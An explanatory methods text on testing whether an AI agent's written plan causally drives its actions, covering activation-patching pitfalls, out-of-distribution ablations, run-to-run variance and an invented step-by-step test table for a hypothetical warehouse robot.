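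Researchers often patch one direction in a layer's activations instead of the whole layer, hoping to isolate a single piece of information such as "turn left". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that this can create a route that the network doesn't normally use. Its example has three hidden numbers, which can be written as

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2·h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The output doesn't depend on h₁, which changes with the input, and h₂ never changes, although changing it would affect the output. Suppose an experimenter takes the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally and patches its value from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0. The patch splits the difference in h₁ equally between h₁ and h₂, so each becomes 0.5. The output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, the same as if the experimenter had patched h₃. The direction therefore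 appears to carry the input to the output in ordinary runs, even though h₂ is always 0 in those runs.

One check is to remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patch only what remains. Here only h₂ remains, and patching it does nothing because it is 0 in both runs. Another check is to measure whether the remaining part varies in ordinary use.

Other researchers disputed that such cases reveal a dormant route, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a more general explanation for suspiciously large effects. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a layer add up to the effect of patching the whole layer. If patching the whole layer moves the output by 1 and patching one direction moves it by 3, patching the rest must move it by −2. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect therefore favours one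 that leaves out whatever in the layer normally offsets its effect.

In a small language model judging film reviews, researchers found a direction that had three times the effect of patching the whole state. Across 14 models, such excess effects largely disappeared at the point just before the output when the researchers trained the direction to match the network's real effect instead of maximising the effect. Inside the networks, some learned directions had an effect where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

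Before patching a learned "left or right" direction in an agent, an inspector should patch the whole hidden state at the same place. If patching the direction changes the agent's behavior much more than patching the whole state does, the direction may be useful for steering the agent but a poor description of how the agent usually decides which way to go.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

An agent may fail when its plan is removed because it has never had to act without one. The removal may leave its text ending in the wrong place or give a layer values outside their usual range. For example, AutoVLA's output changed more when meaningless filler replaced its reasoning than when the reasoning contained a wrong decision.

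Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues demonstrated the problem in GPT-2, using prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model should continue with another number. When they added random noise to the input of all the attention heads, the probability that it did so fell from 88.1% to 26.9%. When they instead gave the heads a different number, the probability stayed at 88.1%. The noise had also disrupted the information that the prompt contained a number, whereas the replacement changed only which number it was. A test of how an agent uses the direction in its plan should therefore replace "left" with "right" in an otherwise normal plan.

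When Tang and colleagues added noise to the futures predicted by robot policies, they kept the average and spread of each channel the same. This made the results easier to interpret, because the robot was less likely to react merely to unusual numbers. A drawback of such gentle damage is that the plan might still work, since language models can recover from corrupted inputs, as *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes.

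Changing the observation can be cleaner than changing the plan. When a driving model gave an object as the reason for its action, Manalu and colleagues removed that object from the camera images and had the model generate new reasoning and a new trajectory. Their editing tool also removed shadows and reflections, and they rejected images that still showed traces of the object, such as glare from a removed car's tail lights. This test shows whether the reasoning and the trajectory change together, but not whether one controls the other.

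### Familiar tasks and small differences

An agent's direct path has usually been trained most on common situations, and it may even have learned what to do in them by copying the planner. Both routes then produce the same action, so removing one changes little. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, for instance, access to a predicted future hardly mattered on familiar tasks but made a big difference on new ones.

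A single average can hide the effect of removing the plan in unusual cases, even if the test set includes a few. Suppose 95% of the cases are familiar and removing the plan has no effect on them, while success falls by 40 percentage points in the other 5%. The average falls by only 2 points. An inspector who mainly cares about rare emergencies should report the results for those cases separately.

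A difference of 2 points might also be smaller than the variation between runs. When Wagner and colleagues hid the reasoning from Alpamayo 2 Super, its average driving score changed from 5.06 to 5.10 out of 10, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.07 across three runs. A rough 95% interval for the true change is -0.14 to +0.22. The result rules out a large average effect, but a loss of 0.14 could still mean that about one scenario in 70 went from a perfect score to a crash.

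AutoVLA's score rose by 0.17 without reasoning, several times the uncertainty in that difference. This is evidence that the reasoning affected its driving, though for the worse. An improvement, like the loss people usually look for when they test dependence, means that the agent was using what they removed or reacting to its absence.

Running the same input twice shows how much change to expect without any intervention. In Li and colleagues' retail tasks, identical runs of GPT-5.4 mini ended differently about 13% of the time, compared with about 5% for Luna. If replacing a plan also changed GPT-5.4 mini's choice 13% of the time, that wouldn't be evidence that the plan affected the choice. Where the software allows it, using the same random numbers in both runs removes much of this variation.

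A test that finds no effect may have missed a small one. If replacing the plan changes none of 100 independently chosen decisions, the true rate of change could still be about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce no changes in 100 trials about one time in 20. Before testing, the inspector should decide how small an effect would be safe to ignore and collect enough cases to detect any larger one.

### A set of tests for one agent

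A hypothetical warehouse robot writes "pass on the left" or "pass on the right" before it goes around a shelf. Its action network receives the text and the camera image. An inspector selects 200 scenes in which both sides are safe and equally quick, and records which side the robot takes. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Test | Invented result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run every scene twice without changes | The side differs in 4% of scenes | A change of about 4% could be chance |
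| 2 | Reword the plan but keep its meaning | The side changes in 5% | Wording has little or no effect on the side |
| 3 | Replace the plan with one for the other side | The side changes in 62% | The plan influences the side but doesn't fully control it |
| 4 | Mirror the image but keep the old plan | The side changes in 36% | The image can also determine the side directly |
| 5 | Remove the plan, blank the image while keeping the plan, then do both | The side changes in 6%, 9% and 51% | Either route is usually enough alone |
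| 6 | Patch only the link from the plan's text to the action network, using activations from the opposite plan | The side changes in 60% | Most of the influence found in step 3 can pass through this link |
| 7 | Repeat step 3 and the removal of the plan in an unfamiliar warehouse | The side changes in 88% and 31% | The robot relies more on its plan there |
| 8 | Train a second robot without written plans | Both robots complete 97% of deliveries in the familiar warehouse | A robot can learn this job without written plans, but the first robot still uses its own |

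The order matters because the early steps are easy to run and their results are needed to interpret the later ones. Without step 1, we couldn't tell whether the 6% in step 5 was more than chance, and we might take it as proof that the robot ignores its plan if we hadn't run step 3. With 200 scenes, the 62% in step 3 has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the slightly lower figure in step 6 isn't evidence of a second link.

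In ordinary use, the robot's plan and its camera would nearly always indicate the same side, so the text would predict its movements well. Editing the text would be a much less reliable way to control the robot. A supervisor who changed "left" to "right" to keep it away from a worker would fail in 38% of the familiar scenes. Before using the text for control, the designers would have to weaken the direct path's influence on the choice of side and then repeat steps 3 and 4.

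If step 3 had changed the side in only 5% of scenes, the inspector could conclude that replacing the text had no measurable effect on the choice of side. But the robot might still have planned its route in its hidden state before writing anything, so the inspector would need to test that state before concluding that the robot acts without a plan.
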